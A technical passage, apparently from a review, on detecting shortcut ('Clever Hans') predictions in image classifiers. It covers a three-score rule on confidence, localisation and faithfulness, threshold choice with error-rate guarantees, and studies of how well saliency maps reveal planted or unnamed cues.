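If the conditions are independent within each group, the rates multiply to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576 for Clever Hans predictions and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06 for sound ones. Requiring all three conditions lowers recall by about a third compared with any single condition, but removes most of the false alarms. Among 10,000 predictions that include 300 Clever Hans predictions, the rule would flag about 173 of the 300 and 582 sound ones, a precision of 23%. The actual precision would probably be lower, because the localisation row corresponds to an AUC of about 0.8, while Han and Kim's overlap scores predicted reliance with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.70.

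Independence is unlikely. With the same individual rates, the joint recall could lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, and the joint false alarm rate anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The exact value depends on how often an image that meets one condition also meets the next:

$$P(C \cap L \cap F) = P(C)\,P(L \mid C)\,P(F \mid C, L)$$

where $C$, $L$ and $F$ stand for meeting the confidence, localisation and faithfulness conditions.

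One likely dependence between the conditions makes detection worse. Confidence limits iAUC, so confident predictions pass the faithfulness test more often than others. In the extreme case, every sound prediction that meets the confidence condition also meets the faithfulness condition. If localisation is still independent of both, the false alarm rate is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, the same as without the faithfulness condition. Suppose also that the 80% of Clever Hans predictions that pass the faithfulness test are all confident. Joint recall is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, compared with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 without the faithfulness condition. Adding the condition would therefore miss 24 more of the 300 Clever Hans predictions without removing any false alarms.

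Another dependence, which the rule was designed around, would help. Heatmaps that wrongly miss the object should tend to fail the faithfulness test. If only 20% of confident, badly localised sound predictions passed the test, instead of 60%, the false alarm rate would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. With recall unchanged at 0.576, precision would rise from 23% to 47%. The faithfulness pass rate should therefore be measured among sound predictions that are already confident and badly localised. A user with labelled images can do this by running the rule with and without the faithfulness condition.

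### An audit of 10,000 images

Suppose a reviewer audits 10,000 predictions and can choose between two thresholds. The loose one has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and the strict one has a recall of 50% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The table shows the outcome if 300 of the predictions are Clever Hans predictions and if only 30 are.

| | Loose, 300 cases | Strict, 300 cases | Loose, 30 cases | Strict, 30 cases |
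|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever Hans predictions flagged | 240 | 150 | 24 | 15 |
| Missed cases | 60 | 150 | 6 | 15 |
| False alarms | 485 | 97 | about 499 | about 100 |
| Precision | 33% | 61% | 5% | 13% |

With 300 cases, the loose setting finds 90 more Clever Hans predictions at the price of 388 more false alarms. It is the cheaper choice if a missed case costs more than 388/90 ≈ 4.3 false alarms. With 30 cases it finds only 9 more, for about 399 more false alarms, so a missed case has to cost more than about 44 false alarms. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of Clever Hans predictions, the loose setting costs less when

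$$\frac{\text{cost of a missed case}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{\text{increase in false alarm rate}}{\text{increase in recall}}$$

If a reviewer needs two minutes to dismiss a false alarm, finding one more case must be worth about nine minutes of work to break even when there are 300 cases, and about an hour and a half when there are 30. The same thresholds can therefore suit one classifier and waste reviewers' time on another, even if the rule has the same recall and false alarm rate on both.

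How much a missed case matters also depends on what the list is for. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier relies on source tags doesn't need every tagged picture. If ten pictures share the shortcut and the strict setting flags each with probability 0.5, independently, it will miss all ten only about 0.1% of the time. But if the cue is a logo on the side of a lorry, the rule may miss all ten for the same reason. Each missed case matters more when a doctor acts on individual predictions, because flagging similar cases doesn't help the patient whose case was missed.

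### What researchers have measured

No study up to December 2026 appears to have measured the three-score rule's missed cases or false alarms, so nobody knows whether rates like those in the audit are realistic. Recent work on other detectors reports error rates, but most of these are not for single images.

*Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) flags a class when its score exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.15. It found 79% of the classes with a planted shortcut, correctly left 83% of the other classes in the same datasets unflagged, and raised no false alarms on datasets without planted shortcuts. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) generates hypotheses about what a classifier relies on and tests them by altering images. Between 50% and 67% of its confirmed hypotheses were right, depending on the dataset and on how strictly the researchers judged a match. *Localising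 Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* assesses the whole model and recommends retraining until a correlation drops below a preset threshold.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) scores single images and evaluates the scores by AUC. Its labels record whether an artefact such as a plaster or a ruler is in the picture, not whether the prediction relies on it. Flagging a picture whose plaster has no effect on the output would therefore count as a success for the detector, even though it is a false alarm in the sense used here.

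A planted cue in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows why recall alone is not enough. A network learned that a white square in the corner means "automobile". On pictures with the square, the Grad-CAM heatmap peaked on it 100% of the time and a gradient map 96%. On clean pictures, Grad-CAM still peaked in that corner 92% of the time and the gradient map 56%. The book treats the 92% as a strength because it reveals the learned shortcut even when no square is visible, but it is a serious problem for a rule that flags single images. An absent square can't have produced the prediction (though its absence might count against "automobile").

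The closest test of confidence and localisation together concerns wrong answers rather than shortcuts. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a transformer (ViT-B/16) on chest X-rays from one American hospital. They tested both on X-rays from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per network. Their localisation score is the share of the heatmap's importance that lies on the chest, divided by the chest's share of the image.

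Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were wrong. Confidence separated right from wrong findings with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.69. The researchers fitted a detector at the training hospital that combined confidence with the agreement between a picture and its mirror image. Adding the localisation score raised the detector's AUC by at most 0.011.

For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, including the localisation score lowered the AUC by 0.023. At the training hospital, heatmaps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors, other things being equal, so their weight in the detector was negative. In Hanoi, they were associated with correct findings. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal came from a different mix of diseases.

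A shortcut often produces a correct answer, so these figures are not error rates for the three-score rule. A heatmap can also land on the chest more easily than on a tumour. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's positive findings had a heatmap less concentrated on the chest than an evenly spread one, so a localisation threshold at that level would have flagged very few of them.

### Fixed or percentile thresholds

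A fixed threshold, such as an IoSR of 0.3, is the same for every dataset. A percentile threshold varies between datasets because it selects a set share of the images, such as the 10% with the lowest IoSR.

Fixed thresholds often transfer badly. In the X-ray study, DenseNet-121's recall for oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, fell from 42.4% at the training hospital to 0.8% at the second American hospital. The network still ranked X-rays with oedema well above the others there, with an AUC of 0.83, but hardly any X-rays with oedema scored high enough to reach the old threshold. Kuturin and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in classifiers that detect AI-generated photographs, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy changed by roughly a factor of two between two test conditions. They warn against carrying a threshold over unchanged.

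The scores in the rule are at least as sensitive to such changes. An IoSR of 0.3 is below average for Grad-CAM but above average for RISE, and iAUC depends on the blur and the number of steps. Percentiles remove these differences in scale if the cases stay in the same order, but they can't correct for a change in what a score means. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only the more confident half of DenseNet-121's positive findings, the share that were wrong in Hanoi fell from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the best localisation lowered it only to 50.3%, and at the training hospital the same selection raised it slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

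A percentile threshold flags a fixed share of images, even when the classifier uses no shortcuts. If a reviewer always takes the most suspicious 250 of 10,000 images and there are no Clever Hans predictions, all 250 are false alarms. If there are 30 Clever Hans predictions, at least 220 of the flagged images are false alarms, and if there are 300, at least 50 cases are missed. Whether an image is flagged also depends on the other images in the collection.

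Setting a separate percentile threshold for each of the three scores doesn't determine how many images meet all three. For example, 1% of images will be among the most confident 20%, the worst localised 10% and the most faithful 50% if the scores are independent, but the share could be anything from none to 10% if they aren't.

A sensible compromise is to use percentiles to decide how many predictions to inspect and fixed thresholds to compare classifiers, after checking the fixed values on each new dataset. Taking the localisation percentile within groups of similar object size would keep small objects from making up most of the flagged predictions. Taking it within each class is riskier, because a class in which most predictions rely on a shortcut would get no more flags than a class in which few do.

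### Choosing thresholds from labelled images

A user who can obtain labels can set the thresholds with the procedure below instead of guessing them. It combines the planted shortcuts and edits described earlier with standard statistical methods.

1. Label a set of predictions with the help of planted shortcuts or edits. Use several kinds of cue, such as a corner tag, an object that touches the target and a tint, because each threshold loses a different kind.

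2. Split the labelled pictures at random into two samples, keeping all versions of the same photograph together.

3. On the first sample, compute the three scores once per picture and store them. Then try a grid of thresholds. Ten values for each gives 1,000 triples, and testing them requires no further runs of the network.

4. Discard every triple that another one beats on both errors. A setting with 70% recall and a 6% false alarm rate loses to one with 80% and 5%. Report the remaining trade-offs, not just a favourite.

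5. Choose among them using the costs and the expected share of Clever Hans predictions in real use. The share in the planted data is artificial, so the precision measured there is too.

6. Apply the chosen triple to the second sample and report its recall and false alarm rate with confidence intervals.

7. Run the rule on the real images, check the flagged ones, and test a random sample of those it did not flag.

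*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives an example of the first step. The researchers put a patch on some dog pictures in CIFAR-10 and later added it to ship pictures. As the share of patched dogs in training rose, accuracy fell on ships with the patch and on dogs without it, which confirmed that the network had learned the shortcut.

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each detects one pattern of atoms in a molecule, which means the evidence each network uses is known from the start. These are graph networks, not image classifiers. They were tested with two versions of the final calculation, and both versions classified the molecules perfectly. Integrated gradients ranked the right atoms above all others in every test molecule for only one of the 14 patterns with one version, but for 11 with the other.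 Thresholds tuned on one network may therefore fail on another that makes the same decisions.

The second sample is necessary because the best of 1,000 triples will look better than it is. Shuffling the truth labels in the first sample and repeating the search is a quick way to check how good the best triple looks by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) uses a similar shuffle to test methods that look for patterns in language models' errors, and finds that confirming the patterns on held-out data reduces false reports.

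Confirming a pattern requires enough cases, though. With small samples, the method in that study confirmed a real pattern about 80% of the time only when the two groups' error rates differed by at least 36 percentage points. Delzer and Bender had the same problem with images. Tuning became unreliable because their validation sets contained too few images that broke the misleading correlation.

Only the Clever Hans predictions count towards the sample size for recall. If the rule flags 240 of 300 such predictions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 84%. If it flags 24 of 30, the interval runs from about 63% to 90%, which is too wide to distinguish a good setting from a mediocre one.

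Checking unflagged images is the only way to estimate recall on shortcuts that nobody planted. In the audit with 300 cases, the strict setting leaves 9,753 images unflagged, 150 of which are missed cases. Suppose a tester edits a random sample of 500 of these and finds 8 missed cases, or 1.6%. That suggests about 156 missed cases among all the unflagged images, and a recall of 150/306 = 49%. But the 95% interval for that rate is roughly 0.7% to 3.1%, so recall could be anywhere from about 33% to 69%. Even if the tester found none in the 500, there could still be nearly 60 missed cases.

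### Guarantees on an error rate

A confidence interval describes a setting that someone has already chosen. Risk-control methods choose the setting so that an error rate stays below a limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, provide one that suits the three-score rule, since it allows several thresholds and several error rates at once. The user sets a limit $\alpha$ and a tolerance $\delta$, and the method returns settings $\hat\lambda$ with

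$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $R$ is the true error rate and the probability refers to the random draw of the calibration sample, the labelled data used to choose the setting.

For each triple, the method starts from the hypothesis that its error rate exceeds $\alpha$ and accepts the triple only if the data contradict this. Suppose the limit on the false alarm rate is 5%, the tolerance is 10%, and the sample contains $n$ = 1,000 sound predictions. If a triple flags $k$ of them, its p-value is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer when the true rate is exactly 5%:

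$$p = P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(1000,\, 0.05) \le k\big)$$

For a single triple fixed in advance, $p$ is below 0.1 as long as $k$ is at most 40, so an observed rate of 4% certifies a true rate below 5%. With 1,000 triples, some would pass by luck. The simplest correction divides the tolerance by the number of triples, so $p$ must be below 0.0001. That limits $k$ to 25, an observed rate of 2.5%. The correction therefore favours very strict thresholds, which miss more cases.

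Testing the triples in a fixed order avoids much of this loss. The user begins with the most promising triple, tests each at the full 10%, and stops at the first failure. The order must not depend on the data used for the tests. For a single threshold, the subset proof shows that the false alarm rate cannot fall as the threshold loosens, so the natural order is from strict to loose.

Combinations of three thresholds have no such obvious order, so Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues learn one from a separate sample in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022). They keep the combinations with the best trade-offs on that sample, sort them by how likely they are to pass, and test them in that order on a second sample. Their experiments used text classifiers with three thresholds that control how much computation to skip, giving 6,480 combinations. Choosing a combination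 without correcting for the search broke the limit on lost accuracy in more than the permitted 10% of trials. Their method stayed within that 10% and saved more computation than the other methods that did.

To limit missed cases as well, the user computes a p-value for each type of error and keeps the larger one. A triple then passes only if it meets both limits. Often none does, so the method returns nothing and the user learns that the scores can't satisfy both.

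Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a simpler method with a weaker guarantee. It needs a single number $\lambda$ that loosens the rule as it grows, for example by relaxing all three thresholds in step. With a loss of 1 for each missed case, it picks the strictest setting for which

$$\frac{\text{missed cases in the sample} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where $n$ is now the number of Clever Hans predictions in the calibration sample. The expected share of missed cases among new Clever Hans predictions is then at most $\alpha$. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit, this expectation averages over the calibration sample as well as the new image, so an unlucky sample can still give a setting with a higher miss rate.

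The next table compares the two methods for a limit of 20% missed cases. The Learn then Test column uses a 10% tolerance and a single setting.

| Clever Hans predictions in the sample | Most misses allowed, Learn then Test | Most misses allowed, conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 | 59 |
| 30 | 2 | 5 |

*Conformal Risk Control* reports an experiment on finding polyps in images of the gut, with the limit set at 10% of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the average stayed within the limit but many individual splits exceeded it.

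Conformal risk control also requires that the loosest setting meet the limit. If the user fixes the confidence and faithfulness thresholds and varies only the localisation threshold, even the loosest setting may not meet it. With the independent rates used earlier, only 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of Clever Hans predictions meet the two fixed conditions, so at least 28% are missed at any localisation threshold.

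Precision is harder to control because it can move in either direction as the thresholds loosen. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their 2022 method can fail by an arbitrary amount for errors like this. Learn then Test still works, as long as Clever Hans predictions are as common in the calibration sample as in real use. Two later papers extend the 2022 method. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a guarantee is possible if adding or removing one calibration example barely affects the result. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a bound that exceeds the limit by a term of order $\sqrt{\log m / n}$ for $m$ candidate settings and $n$ examples. With 1,000 settings and 300 images, the square root is about 0.15 before any constant factor, so a 20% limit would be fairly uninformative.

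Learn then Test assumes that the calibration images and the new ones are independent draws from the same source. Conformal risk control needs only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new images together would not change their joint distribution. Images from a new hospital violate both assumptions. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) adapts the method to data that are not exchangeable, but such adjustments cannot supply labels for a shortcut missing from the calibration sample. If every labelled case involves a corner tag, the guarantee applies only to corner tags, and the rule may still miss every prediction that relies on a tennis court.

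## Can the scores find a shortcut that nobody has named or that has no location?

Users of the three-score rule outline the object, so they don't have to guess a cue in advance. Adebayo and colleagues argue that explanations are least reliable in this situation, when the reader doesn't know what to look for. A cue such as a colour cast is even harder to find, because it covers both the object and its surroundings.

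### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: judging a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a background blur to the training pictures of one class, such as the pre-puberty hands. They used the spurious score described earlier to select spurious networks, which relied on one of the cues, and normal networks, which relied on none.

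They then made heatmaps with four methods based on gradients and compared them in three ways.

| Measure | Heatmaps it compares | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Known Spurious Signal Detection | A spurious network's heatmap on a picture with the cue, and an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue | The method marks a cue that the network uses |
| Cause for Concern | A spurious and a normal network's heatmaps on the same picture without the cue | Clean pictures give no warning |
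| False Alarm | A spurious and a normal network's heatmaps on the same picture with the cue | The normal network looks as if it used the cue |

The next table gives the results for the tag. Each range covers the four methods.

| Task | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65–0.81 | 0.35–0.75 | 0.51–0.68 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.47–0.76 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.45–0.69 |
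| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.39–0.64 | 0.59–0.73 |

Guided backpropagation had the highest value in every cell. Although it was the best method for marking a known tag, it was the worst at telling the two kinds of network apart.

For the blurred background, the known-signal values fell to between 0.13 and 0.35, so the heatmaps hardly marked the cue. The size of this drop is uncertain because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on bone age.

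All these numbers measure image similarity, so a False Alarm Measure of 0.68 does not mean that 68% of alarms are false. Two heatmaps that match everywhere except on the tag could score 0.9, but a reviewer who looked at the tag would never confuse them. Two others that both peak on the tag but differ in background noise could score 0.3, and the reviewer would raise a false alarm every time.

The similarity index, SSIM, compares average brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images. When the averages are equal, it reduces to

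$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + c}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c}$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are the variances of the two windows, $\sigma_{xy}$ is their covariance, and $c$ is a small constant, usually 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1. Two unrelated heatmaps have a covariance of about 0. If their standard deviations are 0.1, SSIM is 0.04, but if they are 0.01, it is 0.82. Faint heatmaps therefore count as similar even when they have nothing in common.

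Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. By that standard, most of their cause-for-concern values for the tag are weak, which would mean the two kinds of network gave visibly different heatmaps on clean pictures. They still conclude that the heatmaps give no warning in the tag's case. They may be right, since gradient heatmaps are noisy and two normal networks might differ just as much, but they don't report a comparison between two normal networks.

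### What 200 people made of the explanations

The same researchers asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier. Of these, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Some saw only the classifier's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction, or TCAV scores. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept, such as floppy ears, that someone has defined with example pictures.

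The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Both groups then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

| Shown to participants | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
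| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group conclusively rejected the spurious classifier, and only with a warning. Even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the normal classifier 4 and the spurious one 3, while people who saw only predictions rated both 4. A one-point drop might lead a careful team to look further, but it would not stop anyone from using the classifier.

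TCAV can only score concepts that somebody has supplied, so it can confirm a suspected cue but can't reveal one that nobody has thought of. A related method, ACE, finds concepts automatically by dividing images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain the evidence even if people fail to notice it. They also criticised the similarity measures because heatmaps of pure noise scored almost the same as heatmaps that the researchers had drawn to be ideal. The noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known signals and 0.996 on the other two. But Adebayo and colleagues report that two random images score close to 0. The scale of the heatmaps probably explains the contradiction.

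Their alternative replaces the human reader with a program.

1. Choose a cue and train 100 networks that rely on it and 100 that do not.

2. Take 70 of each kind, and make explanations for pictures that the networks have not seen.

3. Train a separate classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network produced it.

4. Test this classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

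The cues were a square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole picture. The pictures came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two sets of simple computer-drawn shapes. The table gives scores for heatmaps made with integrated gradients. "Clean" pictures had no cue and belonged to classes that the cue did not mark.

| Cue | dSprites, all pictures | dSprites, clean | 3dshapes, all pictures | 3dshapes, clean |
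|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A person would see nothing wrong with the heatmaps of the clean 3dshapes pictures, but the program almost always correctly detected whether the network relied on the cue. It also did well with the noise, which has no location.

This shows that the information exists, but not that anyone could use it to find an unnamed cue. The program had learned from 140 networks of known type, half of which relied on the cue. Someone auditing a single classifier has no such collection, and would have to choose a cue to build one. The three-score rule also discards most of this information, because it reduces the heatmap to a localisation score and a faithfulness score.

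### Chest X-rays with planted confounders

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more favourable conclusion about some methods. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark area to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training pictures. The test pictures had the same cue in the same proportion, so accuracy could not expose a classifier's reliance on it. Accuracy rose as the cue became more common and was almost perfect at 100%.

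Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the cue's pixels that fall within the top 10% of the heatmap:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{|C \cap T_{10}|}{|C|}$$

where $C$ is the set of pixels that the cue covers and $T_{10}$ the most important tenth of the picture. If a tag covers 200 pixels and 150 of them are in the top tenth, the sensitivity is 0.75. A random heatmap would score about 0.1. The researchers also checked whether the heatmap changed when the cue appeared or disappeared. They used only pictures on which the cue changed the classifier's answer, so they knew that it mattered for each prediction.

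SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP was excellent on the small tag but struggled with the bright lines. Attri-Net, a classifier built to be interpretable rather than an explanation added afterwards, had the most balanced results. It first produces a map for each disease, then predicts from that map with a simple formula.

The gradient-based methods did poorly, and guided backpropagation marked the cue about equally whether or not the classifier relied on it. This agrees with Adebayo and colleagues, who tested four heatmap methods, all based on gradients. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from the choice of methods. The poor results are a concern for the three-score rule, because its inventors used Grad-CAM, which Sun and colleagues also class as a gradient method.

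A follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), adds a summary of what the model uses for each disease and reports that this summary identified planted shortcuts in chest X-rays. The summary would presumably be quicker to read than a heatmap for every patient, but Attri-Net is only an option for someone who can replace the classifier. All three cues in the 2023 study were visible and had a definite location, and no person had to find them.

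### Cues that must matter

Zhou and colleagues ran the strongest test of whether heatmaps highlight an important cue. They used random labels, so the network had to rely on a feature they added to the images: a watermark, a strip of noise, a strip of shifted colour, a darkened centre or a blurred edge. Nearly all of a heatmap's importance should therefore have been in the altered area.

None of the five explanation methods achieved this consistently. SHAP came closest, placing an average of 69% of the importance in areas that covered 40% of the picture. A random heatmap would put 40% there, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to a perfect result.

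The methods were also all unreliable when an alteration was faint, which is when people need them most. Only SHAP on watermarks gave more importance to a cue as it became more visible. For the other cues, SHAP's heatmaps were no more reliable when the alteration was strong. Heatmaps also tended to mark a watermark better when it was present than when the classifier had relied on its absence. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before inspecting a real classifier, developers do a "dry run" in which they train one that must use a known feature and check that the chosen method marks it.

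### What each score would show

The rule supplies an outline of where the evidence should be, which the people in the user study lacked. In a hand X-ray, a tag in the corner is outside the hand, so the rule can flag it even if nobody has thought of tags. This partly answers the objection about unknown cues, though how much depends on the kind of cue.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an object covers 30 of the 100 cells in a picture, and a network classifies the picture with a confidence of 0.95 while relying entirely on something other than the object. As in the earlier boat example, the thresholds are 0.9 for confidence, 0.3 for localisation and 0.5 for faithfulness. The insertion test starts from a blurred picture and restores one cell at a time.

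| Cue | Heatmap | IoSR | Output on blurred picture | iAUC | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag in two corner cells | On the tag | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Texture of the background | Mostly on the background | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Colour of the background | Mostly on the background | 0.10 | 0.50 | At most 0.45 | No |
| Colour cast over everything | Even | 0.30 | 0.90 | At most 0.05 | No |

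The tag is the ideal case because restoring two cells brings back the whole prediction. The texture also passes if the output reaches its full value once half the background is restored.

The colour cast fails two conditions. An even heatmap's IoSR equals the object's share of the picture, here 0.30, whatever the cue. With a smaller object, the cast would meet this condition but still fail the faithfulness test. Blurring leaves the tint intact, so the network is already confident when the test begins. Starting from a grey image instead of a blurred one would remove the tint, but the output would then rise evenly, and the iAUC would still be too low.

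Even a better explanation method could not locate a cue that is spread evenly over the picture, such as a tint. A faithfulness test checks whether a heatmap ranks the pixels in the right order, and for such a cue every order is equally good. Dembinsky and colleagues had the same problem in training, where cutting out the object did not remove the tint.

A shortcut based on blur is an even bigger problem for the insertion test, because the test starts from a blurred picture. If a network has learned that a blurred background means "pre-puberty", that picture already contains the shortcut. The output for that class may then be high at the start and fall as the sharp pixels return.

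Small cues can also cause false alarms. Suppose a normal network ignores the tag, but the heatmap wrongly ranks the tag's two cells highest and the object next. The output stays flat for two steps, then rises evenly to its full value over the next 20. The iAUC is about 0.80, well above the threshold, because two flat steps out of 100 barely lower it. If only the tag cells count as salient, IoSR is 0 and the rule flags the picture. This could happen regularly, since Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps often gave importance to tags that a network did not use.

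### The cue has to be in the test pictures

Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone using heatmaps to check a suspected cue to choose pictures that contain the cue and to explain the class associated with it. The rule depends on the same conditions. If the test set dates from after a hospital stopped using its tag, the rule may flag no pictures even though the classifier still relies on the tag.

Delzer and Bender similarly point out that single heatmaps can look sound because many pictures don't contain the confounder, so a reviewer would have to check many heatmaps. If a cue appears in 1% of pictures, a random sample of 100 pictures has about a 37% chance of not including it, and a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance. The rule has an advantage over manual review here because a program can score every available picture.

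The planted marker in *Introduction to Computer Vision* is an exception. Grad-CAM usually peaked in the marker's corner even on pictures without the marker. The rule could flag such a picture, because ranking one empty corner too highly barely lowers the iAUC.

### Traces of the camera and the file

Shortcuts without a location also occur outside artificial tests. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied traces that cameras and image software leave in the pixels, such as those of JPEG compression, sharpening and focal length. People can hardly see these traces, but they correlate with content because people photograph and process different subjects differently. In a large collection of captioned web images, for instance, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

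To test whether networks learn such links, the researchers recompressed ImageNet with 22 combinations of JPEG settings and assigned one combination to each class. They varied the probability that a picture got its class's settings instead of random ones, and trained a ResNet50 on each version. As the link became stronger, accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures but rose on test pictures with the same link. Test accuracy therefore doesn't reveal the shortcut when the test pictures share it, as with the source tag.

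They measured reliance with a method that needs no heatmap. A program classifies each test picture by the labelled pictures that the network represents as most similar. In one run, pictures of the correct class have the same compression as the test picture and all others have a different one. In the other run, the arrangement is reversed. The distraction score is the difference in accuracy:

$$\Delta_p = |A_{\text{pos-same}} - A_{\text{neg-same}}|$$

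If accuracy is 80% in the first run and 65% in the second, compression accounts for the 15-point difference. The score rose with the strength of the planted link. It was also higher for networks trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, where the natural correlation between compression and class is 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1, than for those trained on ImageNet-1k, where it is 0.047. Both correlations are small, and the training recipes differed slightly, so the planted links are better evidence.

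Networks trained on images whose JPEG settings were linked to their class also became more sensitive to how an image had been resized and to the camera's make and aperture. Reducing sensitivity to one of these traces also reduced sensitivity to others. A tester may therefore not need to name the exact trace to find a shortcut. Recompressing, resizing and slightly recolouring a whole test set, then counting how many predictions change, could reveal a broad range of such shortcuts.

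Kuturin and colleagues found this kind of shortcut by accident. All their genuine photographs had been processed by one service, and all the synthetic ones came from a generator's interface, so the label could be predicted from traces of processing in both the training and the test images. Their detector relied on these traces, and when the researchers removed one, its decisions came to depend on the next.

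### A label for the cue instead of an outline

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method whose requirements are the reverse of the rule's. It needs a label for the suspected attribute, such as each patient's sex, but not the attribute's location in the image. OSCAR compares three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex.

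The method divides every heatmap into cells, ranks the cells by importance, and takes each cell's median rank over the test set. It then asks whether the tested network and the sex network favour the same cells, beyond what the balanced network would explain. With $T$, $S$ and $B$ for the rankings of the tested, sex and balanced networks, the partial correlation is

$$\rho_{TS\cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{TS} - \rho_{TB}\,\rho_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TB}^2)(1-\rho_{SB}^2)}}$$

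If the tested network and the sex network correlate at 0.8, and their correlations with the balanced network are 0.5 and 0.4, the result is 0.6/0.79 ≈ 0.76.

In the main experiments, classifiers learned to recognise blond hair in pictures of faces and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Sex matched the class in all but 50 of 10,000 training pictures. The partial correlation for ResNet50 was 0.96 or 0.97 on faces and 0.90 to 0.92 on X-rays. As the researchers added training pictures that broke the pattern, the correlation became negative on faces but only approached zero on X-rays. They suggest that a negative value indicates a cue in a definite place, such as part of the face, and a value near zero indicates a diffuse one, such as the shadow of breast tissue. This is an interesting hypothesis, but they used only two datasets and did not test it with a planted cue of known extent.

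The study also shows that a network's internal features can contain information about an attribute that the network doesn't rely on, so finding that information doesn't establish a shortcut. A simple classifier could predict a person's gender from the biased face network's features with an AUC of 0.982, and from the balanced network's features with an AUC of 0.972.

OSCAR evaluates the classifier as a whole rather than individual predictions. It also assumes that images are spatially aligned, which is true of portraits and X-rays but not of street scenes. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) keeps each image's rankings separate so that a program can group images by recurring spatial patterns.

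*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to find shortcuts without using either the outline or the label. It maps the concepts inside a vision transformer and the strength of the connections between them, then looks for concepts that strongly influence a class but rarely appear with it in unbiased data. It reports such shortcuts for the ImageNet classes "freight car" and "hummingbird". The criterion suits a watermark, which has no lasting connection with its class. It would probably miss the court around a tennis racket, because rackets and courts appear together in unbiased data too.
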